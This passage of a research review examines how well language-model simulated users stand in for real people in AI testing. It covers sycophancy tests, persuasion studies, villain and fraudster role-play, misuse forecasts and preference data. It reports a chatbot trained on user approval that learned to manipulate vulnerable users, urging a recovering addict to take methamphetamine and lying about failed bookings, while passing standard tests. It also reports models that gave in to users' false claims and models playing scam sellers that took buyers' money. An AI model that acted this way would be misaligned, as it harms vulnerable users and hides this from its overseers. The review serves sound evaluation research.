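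The two faults can also produce the same behaviour. *Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving?* (Do, Sonkar and Sachan, 2026) gave simulated students a wrong answer to a mathematics problem, then feedback from a teacher that addressed the misconception behind the answer, addressed a different misconception, or just said that the answer was wrong. In one dataset, GPT-OSS-120B switched to the correct answer in 96%, 94% and 93% of cases respectively. The simulated student seems to defer to the teacher, but it must already know how to solve the problem to find the right answer from irrelevant feedback. Do and colleagues did not tell the models which misconception the student had, and did not test real students, some of whom might also find the right answer after hearing that theirs was wrong.

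Huang's main result depends on what counts as pushback. After a challenge, 21.2% of Luna's messages were clarifications like "I meant ...", as if the assistant had misread the request, compared with 5.7% of real users' messages. Huang did not count these as pushback, but in a sample of 40 such messages, about half insisted on the original request in different words. Counting half of all these clarifications as pushback would shrink the stance gap between Luna and real users from −12 points to about −5. Counting all of them would make it +3, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

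The result may also depend on which AI judge is used, since one alternative judge gave a gap of +2 points on 100 conversations. Huang had not planned the comparison of correct and incorrect positions in advance, and two AI judges agreed only moderately about which positions were correct. The three Claude simulators played 200 conversations each, so their stance gaps are rough estimates. Huang also selected challenges and endorsements by different methods, so the conversations may differ in more than the assistant's stance.

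### Effects on tests of sycophancy

Sycophancy is an assistant's tendency to agree with the user at the expense of the truth. A common test has a simulated user dispute a correct answer to see whether the assistant gives in. An over-agreeable simulated user would accept the correct answer too soon, so the assistant would face little pressure and seem firmer than it is.

An over-informed simulated user applies pressure at the wrong moments. Luna pushed back most when the assistant was wrong, so an assistant that gives in at those moments is correcting a mistake. Huang concludes that such a test measures fact-checking more than the ability to withstand social pressure. The problem is worst when the assistant has flattered the user by endorsing a false claim. Real users rarely object to this, but Luna did so more than half the time. An assistant trained with Luna as its user might therefore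 wrongly learn that flattery leads to complaints. When the assistant correctly challenged the user, however, Luna pushed back about as often as people did, so this part of a sycophancy test may be fairly realistic.

Test designers can avoid some of these problems by telling the simulated user to keep pushing. *SPINE* (Tang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) had a simulated user defend a false belief for up to 25 turns without ever conceding. On 100 questions with a false premise, GPT-5.6 Terra had endorsed the premise in 25% of conversations after five turns and in 65% after 25 turns. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were 51% and 97%. Real users in WildChat pushed back only about one time in five when challenged, so these figures measure how assistants cope with an exceptionally stubborn user, not how often they give in to ordinary ones.

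The results also depend on how the stubborn user is simulated. DeepSeek V4 Pro gave in to Claude Sonnet 5 in 92% of conversations and to the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 in 75%. When Tang and colleagues limited Sonnet to four persuasion tactics instead of 24, DeepSeek gave in 81% of the time. After five turns, DeepSeek had given in to Sonnet in 50% of conversations and to a fixed script in 20%.

A detailed plan for the simulated user can make it matter less which model plays the part. In *FIGS*, Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026) planned each of the user's five messages and told the simulated user not to back down just because the assistant sounded confident. Across three models playing the user, one assistant was sycophantic in 38–42% of conversations, another in 57–64% and a third in 67–72%. But how often the assistants failed to respond properly to the user's feelings still depended heavily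 on which model played the user. For one assistant, the failure rate rose from 17% to 42% when GPT-6 Astra replaced a weaker model as the user, because Astra kept returning to the feelings the assistant had ignored.

Parikh (2026), in *Conduct Under Pressure*, sent the same scripted messages to 60 models instead of using a simulated user. In one script, a user who claims to teach mathematics insists that 5 × 9 is 54. Newer models gave in less often. Using identical messages makes the comparison fair, but a script can't respond to a good explanation or exploit a hesitant one.

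### Attempts at repair

Huang tried to fix Luna by giving it real users' messages from similar conversations in which the assistant had taken the same stance. Its pushback rate fell to about 24%, closer to the real level, but it still pushed back as often after endorsements as after challenges. Examples chosen at random worked about as well. The examples may have helped Luna imitate how users write without helping it predict when they object.

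Huang then prompted Luna to use only knowledge the user had shown and to react to whether the assistant agreed. This raised the effect of the assistant's stance to 12 points, close to the 10 points for real users in the same sample. Luna pushed back less often when the assistant endorsed its character's incorrect claims (41%, down from 57%). But it pushed back about as often as before when the assistant's challenges were incorrect (54% and 52%), so it was still checking facts. The effect of stance may also have grown simply because the prompt told Luna to react to agreement.

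Other researchers have changed how the simulated person works. Balog and Bakken first had the model extract a limited number of statements from the text, then made it answer using only those. This brought its scores closer to the pupils'. Do and colleagues trained models on examples of students who changed their answer only when the feedback addressed their misconception. In the best case, this raised the difference between the models' responses to relevant and other feedback by 0.56, on a scale where 1 means responding only to relevant feedback. But an AI model wrote the examples, so the models learned what the researchers thought a student should do.

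*LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (2026) reports that belief changes after persuasion were statistically indistinguishable between simulated and real people only when the simulated people started with realistic opinions. Demographic and personality traits contributed little.

Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, use a program separate from the language model to track how strongly a simulated person holds several related beliefs. The language model splits each of the persuader's messages into arguments and scores them, the program uses the scores to adjust the beliefs, and the language model writes the person's reply. An AI judge rated these simulated people 81 out of 100 for human likeness, compared with 80 for real people and about 65 for an ordinary prompted model.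 The judge read only 50 conversations of each kind, and a high rating doesn't show that the simulated people change their minds when real people would.

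## When only a few users can be manipulated

A chatbot can treat nearly everyone well and still seriously harm a few people. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) was an early demonstration of this. A small chatbot trained to please simulated users learned to manipulate only those who rewarded manipulation.

### Training on approval

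Companies have good reasons to train a chatbot on its users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, since the clicks are free and satisfied users come back. But the chatbot may learn to win approval by whatever means work. A user is gameable if the chatbot can get positive feedback from them through harmful means, such as flattery or deception.

The training loop worked as follows:

1. Claude 3.5 Sonnet invented thousands of users and wrote an opening message for each.
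2. The chatbot, a copy of Llama 3 8B, replied.
3. Another language model played the user and rated the reply from 1 to 10.
4. The researchers treated the best-rated sixteenth of the conversations as thumbs up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs down. They then trained the chatbot to write more replies like the best ones and fewer like the worst.
5. The updated chatbot talked to new users, and the loop continued until the ratings stopped rising.

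Williams and colleagues used four settings, at first with only gameable users:

| Setting | The simulated user | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | Struggles with a habit such as gambling or drinking | To encourage the habit |
| Booking | Wants a ticket, but the booking tool fails | To claim success, or talk the user out of the trip |
| Advice | Is unsure whether to try something harmful | To leave out the risks |
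| Politics | Asks a question that reveals a political view | To agree, however extreme the view |

Llama 3 8B developed the harmful behaviour within a few rounds, despite its earlier safety training. Larger models, up to 27 billion parameters, learned it too.

Williams and colleagues acknowledge that parts of the set-up are unrealistic. For example, the booking tool always fails, and users who take the harmful step in the advice setting always enjoy it. The experiment shows that training on approval can produce manipulation, but it doesn't measure how often that would happen.

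### Finding the gullible users

In the booking setting, even a sensible user would believe the lie, because users can't see that the tool has failed. In therapy conversations, whether a user can be manipulated depends on the person. Many people with a gambling problem would rather hear a hard truth than encouragement, so Williams and colleagues repeated this setting with a mixed population.

The researchers had Claude describe gameable users as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and everyone else as independent. The chatbot could read these descriptions in its notes on each user. The researchers also gave the rating model matching instructions. In conversations about overspending, the rating model had to assume that gameable users wanted the chatbot to approve of the spending and that other users wanted the chatbot to advise against it.

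Even when only 2% of the users were gameable, the chatbot learned to encourage their harmful habits while giving everyone else appropriate advice. In one example, a chatbot trained with 10% gameable users responded to Pedro, a restaurant owner who had been off methamphetamine for three days and was tempted to take some to get through his shifts. The chatbot urged him to take the drug when the notes described him as overly dependent on its guidance. When they described him as open to other ways of managing stress, it praised his three days off the drug and questioned whether he needed it for his job.

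In one variant, the notes described users who could be manipulated as liking red and the others as liking blue, without mentioning gullibility. The chatbot learned to target the users who liked red, and did so faster than it had learned to target users described as gullible, perhaps because the word "gullible" had made it more careful. It could therefore learn whom to target from a detail that predicted approval, without understanding vulnerability.

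Another variant removed the notes and had both kinds of user open with the same messages, so the chatbot could tell them apart only by talking to them. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of those with the others.

However, half the users in these variants were gameable, which makes targeting much easier. If *p* is the probability that a particular user is gameable, manipulation raises the expected rating when

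*p × (rating gained if the user is gameable) > (1 − p) × (rating lost if not)*

If the gain and the loss are equal, manipulation is worthwhile only when *p* is above 50%. Even a slight hint is enough when half the users are gameable, but when only 2% are, the hint has to be more than 49 times as common among them as among the rest. The notes in the 2% experiment provided such a hint because they practically labelled the gameable users. Real users seldom come with a label, so the experiment doesn't show that a chatbot could find an unlabelled 2%.

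### Why standard tests missed it

Williams and colleagues put the trained chatbots through three public tests. One checks whether a chatbot's answers to quiz questions change when the user suggests an answer. Another checks whether its feedback on a poem, an argument or a mathematical solution becomes kinder when the user claims to like it or to have written it. The third measures how often it completes sentences with toxic text.

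The scores often didn't change even for chatbots trained entirely on gameable users. For the therapy chatbot trained with 2% gameable users, they were the same as before training. The tests contain nothing that would mark the user as gameable, so a chatbot that misbehaves only with gameable users will pass them.

Safety training made the problem harder to see. When the researchers added standard safety data to the training, the chatbots scored better on the tests, but the therapy chatbot remained harmful. Using GPT-4o mini to remove harmful conversations from the training data reduced the harm in some settings. In the booking setting, however, the chatbot stopped lying about the booking and instead steered users away from making one, which is harder to detect.

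### How many simulated users a test needs

The therapy chatbot became manipulative because the researchers included vulnerable people among the simulated users. If every simulated user had wanted good advice, encouraging a gambler would have earned a low rating, and training would have discouraged it. Idealized simulated users can therefore hide this kind of harm completely. GPT-6 Luna tended to object to flattery, so it would be a poor choice for simulating users in such an experiment.

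The same problem arises when a developer tests a finished chatbot. If a share *v* of the population is vulnerable and she draws *n* simulated users at random, then

*chance of including at least one vulnerable user = 1 − (1 − v)^n*

| Vulnerable share | Chance with 100 users | Users needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 87% | 149 |
| 0.2% | 18% | 1,497 |
| None | 0% | No number is enough |

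If 0.2% of users can be manipulated, that would be 20,000 people for a chatbot with ten million users. A bigger sample helps to find such people only if the simulated population includes them.

The developer also has to notice the harm. If 2% of users are vulnerable and the chatbot manipulates three-quarters of them, 100 conversations have a 78% chance of including at least one case of manipulation. The users' ratings won't reveal it, because vulnerable users are pleased with the bad advice and raise the average, so someone other than the simulated user has to judge the conversations.

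Random sampling is also an inefficient way to find rare users. The developer could instead simulate 50 vulnerable users and 50 ordinary ones, measure the harm in each group, and weight the results by each group's share of real users. This would work well if she knew how many real users are vulnerable and how they behave, but she usually knows neither.

### How far a chatbot moves real people

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) tested Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Each participant considered a public policy, a choice between a safe and a risky investment fund, or a choice between two invented food supplements, and gave their view on a scale from 0 to 100. About a third then read cards that favoured one side, and the rest talked to the chatbot for at least five exchanges.

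The chatbot always had a hidden goal, which was to win the participant over to one side. In one group, the researchers told it not to deceive anyone. In the other, they told it to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or guilt. Afterwards, participants gave their view again and could put some of their bonus payment behind it. The counts published with the study give these percentages:

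| | Cards | Chatbot with a hidden goal | Chatbot told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed sides on the policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Changed sides on the fund | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Changed sides on the supplement | 46% | 41% | 55% |
| Donated to a campaign | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| Invested their bonus | 52% | 60% | 62% |
| Paid for a supplement trial | 10% | 10% | 11% |

(The first three rows include only people who started on the side the cards or the chatbot argued against.)

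The chatbot clearly changed more minds than the cards on policy and investment. On supplements, it did so only when it had instructions to manipulate. It had less effect on what people did with their money, and only the increase in investment was statistically significant. Some participants may have changed sides because the chatbot gave them a good reason, so these figures measure persuasion in general, not just manipulation.

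Instructing the chatbot to manipulate usually made little difference to the outcome, although it greatly changed what the chatbot wrote. In the policy conversations, 30.3% of its replies contained a manipulative tactic with these instructions and 8.8% without them. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less belief change. Counting manipulative phrases in simulated conversations therefore does not measure how many people the chatbot would influence.

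The researchers also had the chatbot talk to simulated participants about the same policies. It used manipulative tactics in 64.5% of replies with the instructions and 22.3% without them, more than twice as often as with real people. Akbulut and colleagues think this probably happened because the simulated participants talked differently. They had given these participants set levels of expertise and resistance, and a more resistant participant may have provoked more pressure.

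### Too easy or too hard to persuade

Studies disagree on whether simulated people change their minds as often as real ones. *AI persuading AI vs AI persuading Humans* (Doudkin, Pataranutaporn and Maes, 2025) found simulated people too easy to persuade. The study tested chatbots and fixed texts that encouraged environmentally friendly behaviour, such as using less plastic, on about 1,200 Americans, 1,200 simulated people based on those participants' profiles, and another 1,200 with invented profiles. The real people's attitudes barely moved, while both simulated groups shifted significantly. The group based on real profiles came closer to the real result but still overstated the effect.

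When simulated people are too easy to persuade, a useless message looks effective, which is a serious problem for someone planning a campaign. In a test for manipulation, the same error mostly causes false alarms. But it can also hide targeting, because if the same trick works on everyone, a chatbot can succeed without treating people differently.

In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) found that some language models underestimate how much a conversation shifts people's views, while others overestimate it. Their 1,035 participants asked GPT-4o for everyday advice, and in some conversations it had a hidden aim, such as making the user more dependent on it. Before and after the conversation, participants rated their agreement with a related statement from 0 to 100. Four language models then read each conversation and the first rating, and predicted the second.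 On average, GPT-4o underestimated the shift towards agreement by 1.3 points, while Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.1 70B overestimated it by 2.1 and 2.8 points.

These averages make the predictions look better than they were. Participants' ratings moved by about 16 points on average, in one direction or the other, so a forecast of no change would have been off by about 16 points per person. The four models were off by 14.3 to 16.6 points, so most of them hardly improved on that forecast. Their predictions did partly track who would move, with correlations between 0.38 and 0.46. Adding the participants' demographic and personality profiles did not consistently help. These results are for prediction, and the models might do better or worse when playing the participant.

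In Chen and colleagues' comparison with Reddit users, the models gave too little weight to emotional appeals and too much to signs of credibility, such as expertise. People responded better to replies that brought in something new, while the models preferred replies that stayed close to the original post. These differences could matter more for manipulation than the average rate of persuasion does, because manipulation often works through emotion. A simulated person who is persuaded as often as real people are might still resist an emotional appeal that would work on a real person and accept a dry argument that wouldn't.

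People also react differently once they know they are being manipulated. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026), 488 people asked for advice from a chatbot with a harmful hidden aim. Some of them used an interface that pointed out manipulative tactics and explained the chatbot's likely motive. Their beliefs moved 78% less towards the chatbot's goal than those of people without the interface. A simulated user who recognizes every manipulative tactic might therefore behave like someone who has seen these warnings. None of these studies tested this, but it would follow naturally from the excess knowledge that simulated users show elsewhere.

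### Who believes false claims

Tests of targeting also depend on which people are vulnerable. *Overstating Attitudes, Ignoring Networks* (Choi, Young and Ferrara, 2026) examined who is vulnerable to false claims, such as the claim that vaccinated people emit Bluetooth signals. It used two American surveys, one on health (486 people) and one on climate change (377), and a South Korean survey on pandemic politics (708). Participants rated how accurate each claim was and how willing they were to share it. Language models then answered the same questions using a profile of each participant's demographic traits, attitudes, habits and the people they talked to.

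The simulated answers correlated moderately with the real ones. But they were far too orderly:

| | Health | Climate | Politics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation between believing and sharing, real people | 0.61 | 0.42 | 0.34 |
| Correlation between believing and sharing, simulated people | 0.93 | 0.96 | 0.75 |
| Variation in belief explained by the profile, real people | 7% | 10% | 23% |
| Variation in belief explained by the profile, simulated people | 83% | 76% | 74% |

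Real people sometimes share a claim they doubt, for instance because it is entertaining or shows which side they are on, but simulated people share only what they believe. A platform that tested a fact-checking label on simulated people would therefore expect the label to reduce sharing almost as much as belief, which may not happen with real users.

The simulated people's beliefs also followed closely from their profiles, especially from attitudes such as trust in science. Who they talked to made almost no difference, although it helped to predict real people's answers. Part of the contrast is probably an artefact, because Choi and colleagues averaged the answers of many models before calculating these figures, and averaging removes random variation that remains in a single person's answer. It is harder to explain in this way why social contacts made so little difference.

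If vulnerability to manipulation works similarly, simulated victims will be too easy to identify. A chatbot could pick them out from their profiles, as Williams and colleagues' chatbot did from its notes. Real profiles would give weaker hints, so a chatbot would have to learn more from the conversation. A developer looking for vulnerable users could also test only those who distrust science and miss the educated user whose friends all believe the claim. But believing a false claim differs from rewarding a chatbot for bad advice, and these studies include no comparable data on gameable users.

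### The case for simulated victims

Researchers can't ethically encourage real gamblers to gamble until some relapse. Williams and colleagues give this as one reason for not using real users, along with the cost of repeatedly retraining a chatbot on their feedback. Studies with real participants stay well below this level of harm. Shen and colleagues avoided topics such as self-harm and illegal activity, told participants about the deception afterwards, and warn that their results may underestimate manipulation when more is at stake. Akbulut and colleagues used invented funds and supplements. They note that they could prompt a chatbot to treat simulated participants more aggressively than would be acceptable with people.

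Real people appear to be at risk. Williams and colleagues note that the best-known cases of chatbots encouraging vulnerable people to do something very harmful occurred on some of the few platforms known to train on user feedback. This doesn't prove that the training was responsible, but given the risk, simulation is better than waiting for evidence from real victims.

How realistic simulated victims need to be depends on the claim they are used to support. Williams and colleagues argue that their main result holds as long as a small fraction of real users would reward harmful replies. This seems right for therapy talk, though it leaves open how easily a chatbot could identify those users. The argument is enough to justify looking for targeted manipulation before releasing a chatbot trained on user approval, but not to estimate how many people the chatbot would harm.

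For that estimate, a developer would need simulated people who respond to mild manipulation as real people do. She could run them through the investment study and check whether about 35% change sides after reading the cards and 62% after talking to the chatbot. The results should also differ by country, since Indian participants differed significantly from British or American ones in 22 of 24 comparisons. She could then add warnings like those of Smith and colleagues and check whether they reduce the influence by about as much as they did for real people.

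She would also have to vary why people are vulnerable. Some users may reward bad advice because they are lonely, others because they can't check it, or because it feels good now and the harm comes later. A population in which every victim is just gullible would leave out most of these reasons. The signs of vulnerability should be as faint as they are in real conversations, and at least some should appear only after several messages.

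All these checks would still use mild manipulation. Someone who moves her savings into a riskier fund after talking to a chatbot might ignore it if it told her to start drinking again. For severe harm, the only direct comparison is with records of real conversations that went wrong.

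## Simulated people who cannot play bad actors

Misuse differs from manipulation by a chatbot in that the user is the one who means harm, for example a fraudster who wants help writing to his targets. To learn how often an assistant would help such a user, its developer needs simulated users who can lie patiently and still seem harmless. Yi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Too Good to be Bad*, had language models play characters from fiction and found that the models played villains worse than heroes.

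### From moral paragon to villain

Yi and colleagues started from a large collection of fictional scenes and had Gemini 2.5 Pro assign each character to one of four moral levels:

| Level | Share of the collection | Average score in the test |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Moral paragon: virtuous and altruistic | 23.6% | 3.21 |
| 2. Flawed but good: means well, sometimes acts badly | 46.3% | 3.14 |
| 3. Egoist: puts their own interests first, without necessarily wishing harm | 27.5% | 2.71 |
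| 4. Villain: sets out to harm others or cause chaos | 2.6% | 2.62 |

The collection contains 54,591 portrayals in 23,191 scenes. Villains are rare in it, so Yi and colleagues built a balanced test of 800 characters from 325 scenes, with 200 at each level. The paragons include Jean Valjean, who must decide whether to confess to his past crimes to save an innocent man, and the villains include Joffrey Baratheon, a cruel young king facing a starving crowd. Each model received the character's profile, the scene, and an instruction to perform as an expert actor, which was meant to make refusals less likely.

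Language models then rated the performances. They listed every point where a character acted against the profile and gave each lapse a severity from 1 to 5. The score is

*5 − 0.5 × (sum of severities) − 0.1 × (highest severity) + 0.15 × (number of times the character speaks)*

A character who speaks eight times and has two lapses, of severity 2 and 3, scores 5 − 2.5 − 0.3 + 1.2 = 3.4. The 1.2 compensates for the extra chances to lapse in a long dialogue.

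The average villain scored 0.59 points below the average paragon, about the deduction for one extra minor lapse. The models played villains somewhat less faithfully than heroes, but the villains were still recognizable. Most of the drop (0.43 points) came between level 2 and level 3, so the models had more trouble with the step to selfishness than with the further step to malice. This matters well beyond tests for crime, because any realistic population includes people who pad an insurance claim or let others pay for a shared good.

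### Crude aggression in place of deceit

In one scene, a cunning queen called Maeve tries to charm her way into the tower of Erawan, a paranoid king. When Claude Opus 4.1 played both characters, Maeve called Erawan an "arrogant fool", and he shoved her and threatened to send her back in pieces. GLM-4.6, which had the best villain score, wrote a tense exchange of smiles and veiled provocations. Raters deducted 16 points from Claude's version and 8 from GLM's. Yi and colleagues suspect that safety training discourages deceptive language more than open hostility. If so, a simulated fraudster might bully an assistant instead of flattering it as a real one would, which would make him much easier to refuse.

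The scores for particular traits support this explanation only partly. Among the villains' negative traits, hypocrisy (3.55), deceit (3.54) and selfishness (3.52) had the highest average penalties, while manipulativeness (3.39) and cruelty (3.33) had lower ones. Training a model to be honest and helpful could plausibly cause this. But honesty training doesn't explain why models are also bad at playing loyal characters. Loyal paragons had a penalty of 3.43, higher than manipulative villains, and the 23 loyal villains had 3.74, higher than deceitful ones.

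Models that do well as chatbots do not necessarily play villains well. Yi and colleagues compared their results with Arena, a leaderboard based on people's votes between chatbot answers. GLM-4.6 ranked first at playing villains and tenth on Arena, while Claude Opus 4.1 with reasoning ranked 14th at playing villains and shared first place on Arena. Across the 18 entries, the correlation between the two scores was about 0.04. All 18 are strong chatbots, so a weak one might still play villains worse. Yi and colleagues attribute the Claude models' low ranks to strong safety training, but Grok 4 Fast's scores fell by a similar amount from paragon to villain roles (0.72 to 0.75 points, compared with 0.64 to 0.81 for the Claude models).

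*Identifying and Mitigating Bottlenecks in Role-Playing Agents* (Jun, Choi and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence on the cause. It tested five open models on 211 characters, and all five played immoral characters worse. Jun and colleagues then rewrote profiles to reverse the characters' morals. When good characters became bad, two models' scores in group scenes fell by 20 and 22 points, which is a large drop because their good characters normally averaged 45 and 38. When bad characters became good, the scores rose by only 2 and 3 points. Rewriting probably made the profiles harder to play whichever way the morals changed, so the drops of 20 and 22 points overstate the effect of morality.

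They also tested one model, OLMo 3.1, before and after training on preference data. Its fidelity score rose slightly for moral characters, from 15.9 to 16.7, but fell from 13.4 to 7.0 for immoral ones. This is more direct evidence than SimBench offers that training on preference data makes some kinds of people harder to simulate. Human raters found the same overall gap between moral and immoral characters, so the AI judge probably did not simply prefer nice characters.

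### Three reasons a bad actor may be missing

The simplest reason a set of simulated people has no bad actors is that nobody wrote any. If a persona prompt lists only age, income and zip code, a post-trained model will usually play the person as honest. A tester can check for this by counting the persona prompts that give the person a harmful aim.

Another reason is that the model refuses the part, which is not always obvious. Squire (2026), in *I Do Intend to Deliver*, asked ten models to play a dishonest seller on an online marketplace, who takes a delivery fee for an item that never arrives. Each model had 120 conversations with simulated buyers. Squire recorded what happened to the buyer's money, with these results for six of the models:

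| Model playing the seller | Refused, or warned the buyer | Let the buyer pay on delivery | Took money in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.7 | 120 | 0 | 0 |
| Muse Spark | 55 | 1 | 58 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 7 | 88 | 25 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0 | 41 | 78 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol Pro | 0 | 29 | 90 |
| Kimi K3 | 13 | 4 | 99 |

(In the remaining conversations, the buyer left or the two settled nothing.)

When Opus was supposed to play a dishonest seller, it took the money in 21% of conversations and usually acted as an honest seller instead. A tester who counted only refusals and warnings would conclude that it played the role 94% of the time. Opus let the buyer pay on delivery in 88 conversations, and in half of those it did not say that it was departing from the script. A marketplace that used Opus to test its fraud detection would therefore label many simulated honest sellers as fraudsters.

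Finally, a model may accept the part but play it badly, as Claude did with Maeve. To tell this apart from a quiet refusal, a tester can check whether the simulated person keeps pursuing the harmful aim, and can read the model's reasoning where it is available. In Squire's study, sellers who stayed in the part took the money in 48% of conversations if they had recognized the scam, and in 85% if their reasoning showed no sign that they had. This suggests that many sellers were honest because the model was reluctant, not because it lacked skill.

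If the simulated person does keep pursuing the aim, the tester can have the same model play an honest version of the same character. If the model plays both versions poorly, that suggests it is a weak actor in general, but if it plays only the dishonest version poorly, that suggests the character's dishonesty is the problem. She should also compare the simulated messages with messages from real cases, and see whether her assistant responds to both in the same way. Asking colleagues whether the fraudster seems realistic is a weaker check, because they may expect fraudsters to behave like film villains.

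### Fiction is not fraud

The fraud studies show that language models can deceive patiently, though the villain study alone might suggest otherwise. In Squire's experiment, 61% of the 1,200 conversations ended with the buyer paying in advance. When a wary buyer wanted to know who the seller was, some models invented an identity and got paid. The figure shows that most of the models were willing to play a plausible cheat. It doesn't measure how often real buyers would fall for the scam, because the same model played both sides and the prompt told the buyer it was in a simulation.

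In *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) tested deception on real people. For a week, 22 participants exchanged messages with two partners they believed were human, but one was a language model. Participants trusted the model more and complied with its requests 46% of the time, compared with 18% for the human partner. The sample is small, but the result is the opposite of what the villain study would lead us to expect.

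The difference may lie in what each part requires a model to write. Gressel and colleagues also interviewed 145 insiders from organizations that run romance scams, in which fraudsters befriend or court victims before taking their money. In one organization they mapped in detail, 87% of the staff worked on making contact and building trust. Most of a romance scammer's messages are therefore friendly, and assistants are very good at writing those. Maeve's profile calls her cruel and deceitful, which may be enough to trigger a model's safety training. None of these studies gave both tasks to the same models, so this explanation is a guess.

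Gressel and colleagues ran romance-scam conversations through three popular safety filters, and the filters flagged none of them. A developer who tested such a filter on simulated villains who shout and threaten would get a much better result.

An unconvincing simulated criminal can still be useful in a safety test. If an assistant helps someone who is obviously a criminal, it will probably help a subtler one too, so the developer has found a real problem. But a refusal is only weak evidence that the assistant would also refuse the subtler one. In *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios*, Mai, Gausen and colleagues (2026) had law-enforcement experts check their test requests. They found that models gave less help when the criminal intent was explicit, by an average of 0.86 points on a six-point scale, although 88.5% of all responses scored two or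 below.

### Hostile and careless users

Comparisons with real rule-breakers are scarce. None of these studies compares simulated fraudsters with records of real fraudsters using an AI system. There is somewhat more evidence on hostility, which is easy to find on social media.

In *Computational Turing Test Reveals Systematic Differences Between Human and AI Language* (2025), Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues had nine open models write replies in the style of real users of X, Bluesky and Reddit. On all three platforms, a reply's toxicity was one of the best clues to whether a person or a model had written it. Some base models were harder to tell from people than the assistants were, which fits the other evidence on post-training.

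A simulated population can also contain hostile people but lack the groups they form. *An Empirical Study of Collective Behaviors and Social Dynamics* (2026) examined a social network whose users are all language models. As in human networks, most of the toxic posts came from moderately toxic users. But toxic users were less likely to follow each other than in a human network (0.10 compared with 0.20, on an index where 0 means users mix at random and 1 means they follow only similar users). A moderation tool evaluated on this network would be tested on too few groups of toxic users who encourage each other.

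Many security problems start with careless rather than malicious users, and simulations of careless users are mediocre too. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Can LLM Agents Simulate End-User Security and Privacy Attitudes*, compared 12 models with the results of 15 studies of real people, for instance on whether a casual-looking website gets people to disclose more than a formal one. The models averaged between 50 and 64 out of 100. In the tests of behaviour, a simulation in which the website's look made no difference would score 50. Telling the models to weigh costs and benefits with limited attention raised scores, to above 95 in some of the behaviour tests.

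### Estimates of misuse

The three reasons affect different parts of an estimate, which a developer can write as

*rate of harmful help = share of users with a harmful aim × share of those who pursue it × chance that the assistant helps them*

Suppose 1% of real users ask for help with fraud, and the assistant helps them 20% of the time. That makes 200 harmful replies per 100,000 conversations. A developer gives 1% of her simulated users the same aim, but the model simulating them plays 60% of them as honest. The rest make such crude attempts that the assistant helps only 5% of the time. She measures 20 harmful replies per 100,000 conversations, a tenth of the real rate. If she had included no fraudsters, she would have measured zero, however often the assistant helped real ones.

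Better acting can correct the second and third factors but not the first, because the designer decides how many fraudsters a simulation contains. The same applies to vulnerable users, and *SimAI* (2026) describes safety estimates as conditional on the range of behaviour the simulator covers. Conversely, a developer who makes half of her simulated users criminals will greatly overestimate misuse unless she reweights the results.

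One way to avoid the problem is to start with real users' conversations. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations with earlier models and removed identifying information. They cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages, had a new model write the next reply, and used an AI grader to count bad replies in 20 categories, such as banned sexual content or deceiving the user. These counts served as a forecast, which they compared with what happened after the new model's release.

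The researchers compared the replayed conversations with a set of difficult prompts that had tripped up earlier models. Among types of banned content whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the replayed conversations correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall 92% of the time, while the difficult prompts did so 54% of the time. Difficult prompts show how a model handles hard cases, but not how often those cases come up.

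The forecasts of actual rates were less reliable. For one kind of cheating by the model, the forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000, but the real rate was 35.2. For GPT-5.4, the method did no better overall than assuming that rates would stay the same as the previous model's, although it did better in most of the categories where the rate changed substantially.

Replayed conversations include bad actors in roughly their real proportions, but only those whose conversations are in the data. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues left out temporary chats, business accounts, software that connects to the model directly, and users who had not agreed to let their data be used. A careful fraudster probably belongs to one of these groups. The method also covers only one reply at a time, so it can't show what a fraudster would do after a refusal. Researchers outside OpenAI can run a similar test on the public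 WildChat conversations, which gave weaker but informative forecasts.

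## Simulated annotators and the loss of disagreement in preference data

Unlike replayed conversations, which test a finished assistant, simulated annotators help shape the assistant during training. If simulated annotators agree on questions that divide real users, the assistant learns a single answer to those questions.

### How votes become scores

From many thousands of choices between two answers, developers train a reward model, a program that gives any answer a score. They then train the assistant to write answers that score highly. The standard link between choices and scores is the Bradley-Terry model:

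*chance that a rater prefers A to B = 1 / (1 + exp(score of B − score of A))*

The scores that best fit a set of votes therefore differ by

*score of A − score of B = ln(votes for A / votes for B)*

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) includes a request that divided human raters, which asked whether a gold or a silver necklace is the better gift. One answer had 356 words and the other 53. Under the Bradley-Terry model, if 60 of 100 people preferred the longer answer, the two answers' scores would differ by ln(60/40) = 0.41. If 98 of 100 simulated annotators preferred it, the difference would be ln(98/2) = 3.89.

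Training then multiplies each answer's probability by exp(score/β), as with the simulated negotiator, so a smaller β means a bigger change. If the assistant was equally likely to write either answer before training and β is again 0.5, training on the human votes raises the probability of the long answer to 69%. After training on the simulated votes, the assistant writes the short answer about once in 2,400 requests, although 40% of people wanted it.

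The large difference can also distort other comparisons. If nine out of ten raters prefer an accurate answer to an inaccurate one, the difference for accuracy is ln(90/10) = 2.20. A reward model that added these differences would rank a long, inaccurate answer above a short, accurate one if trained on the simulated votes, but not if trained on the human ones.

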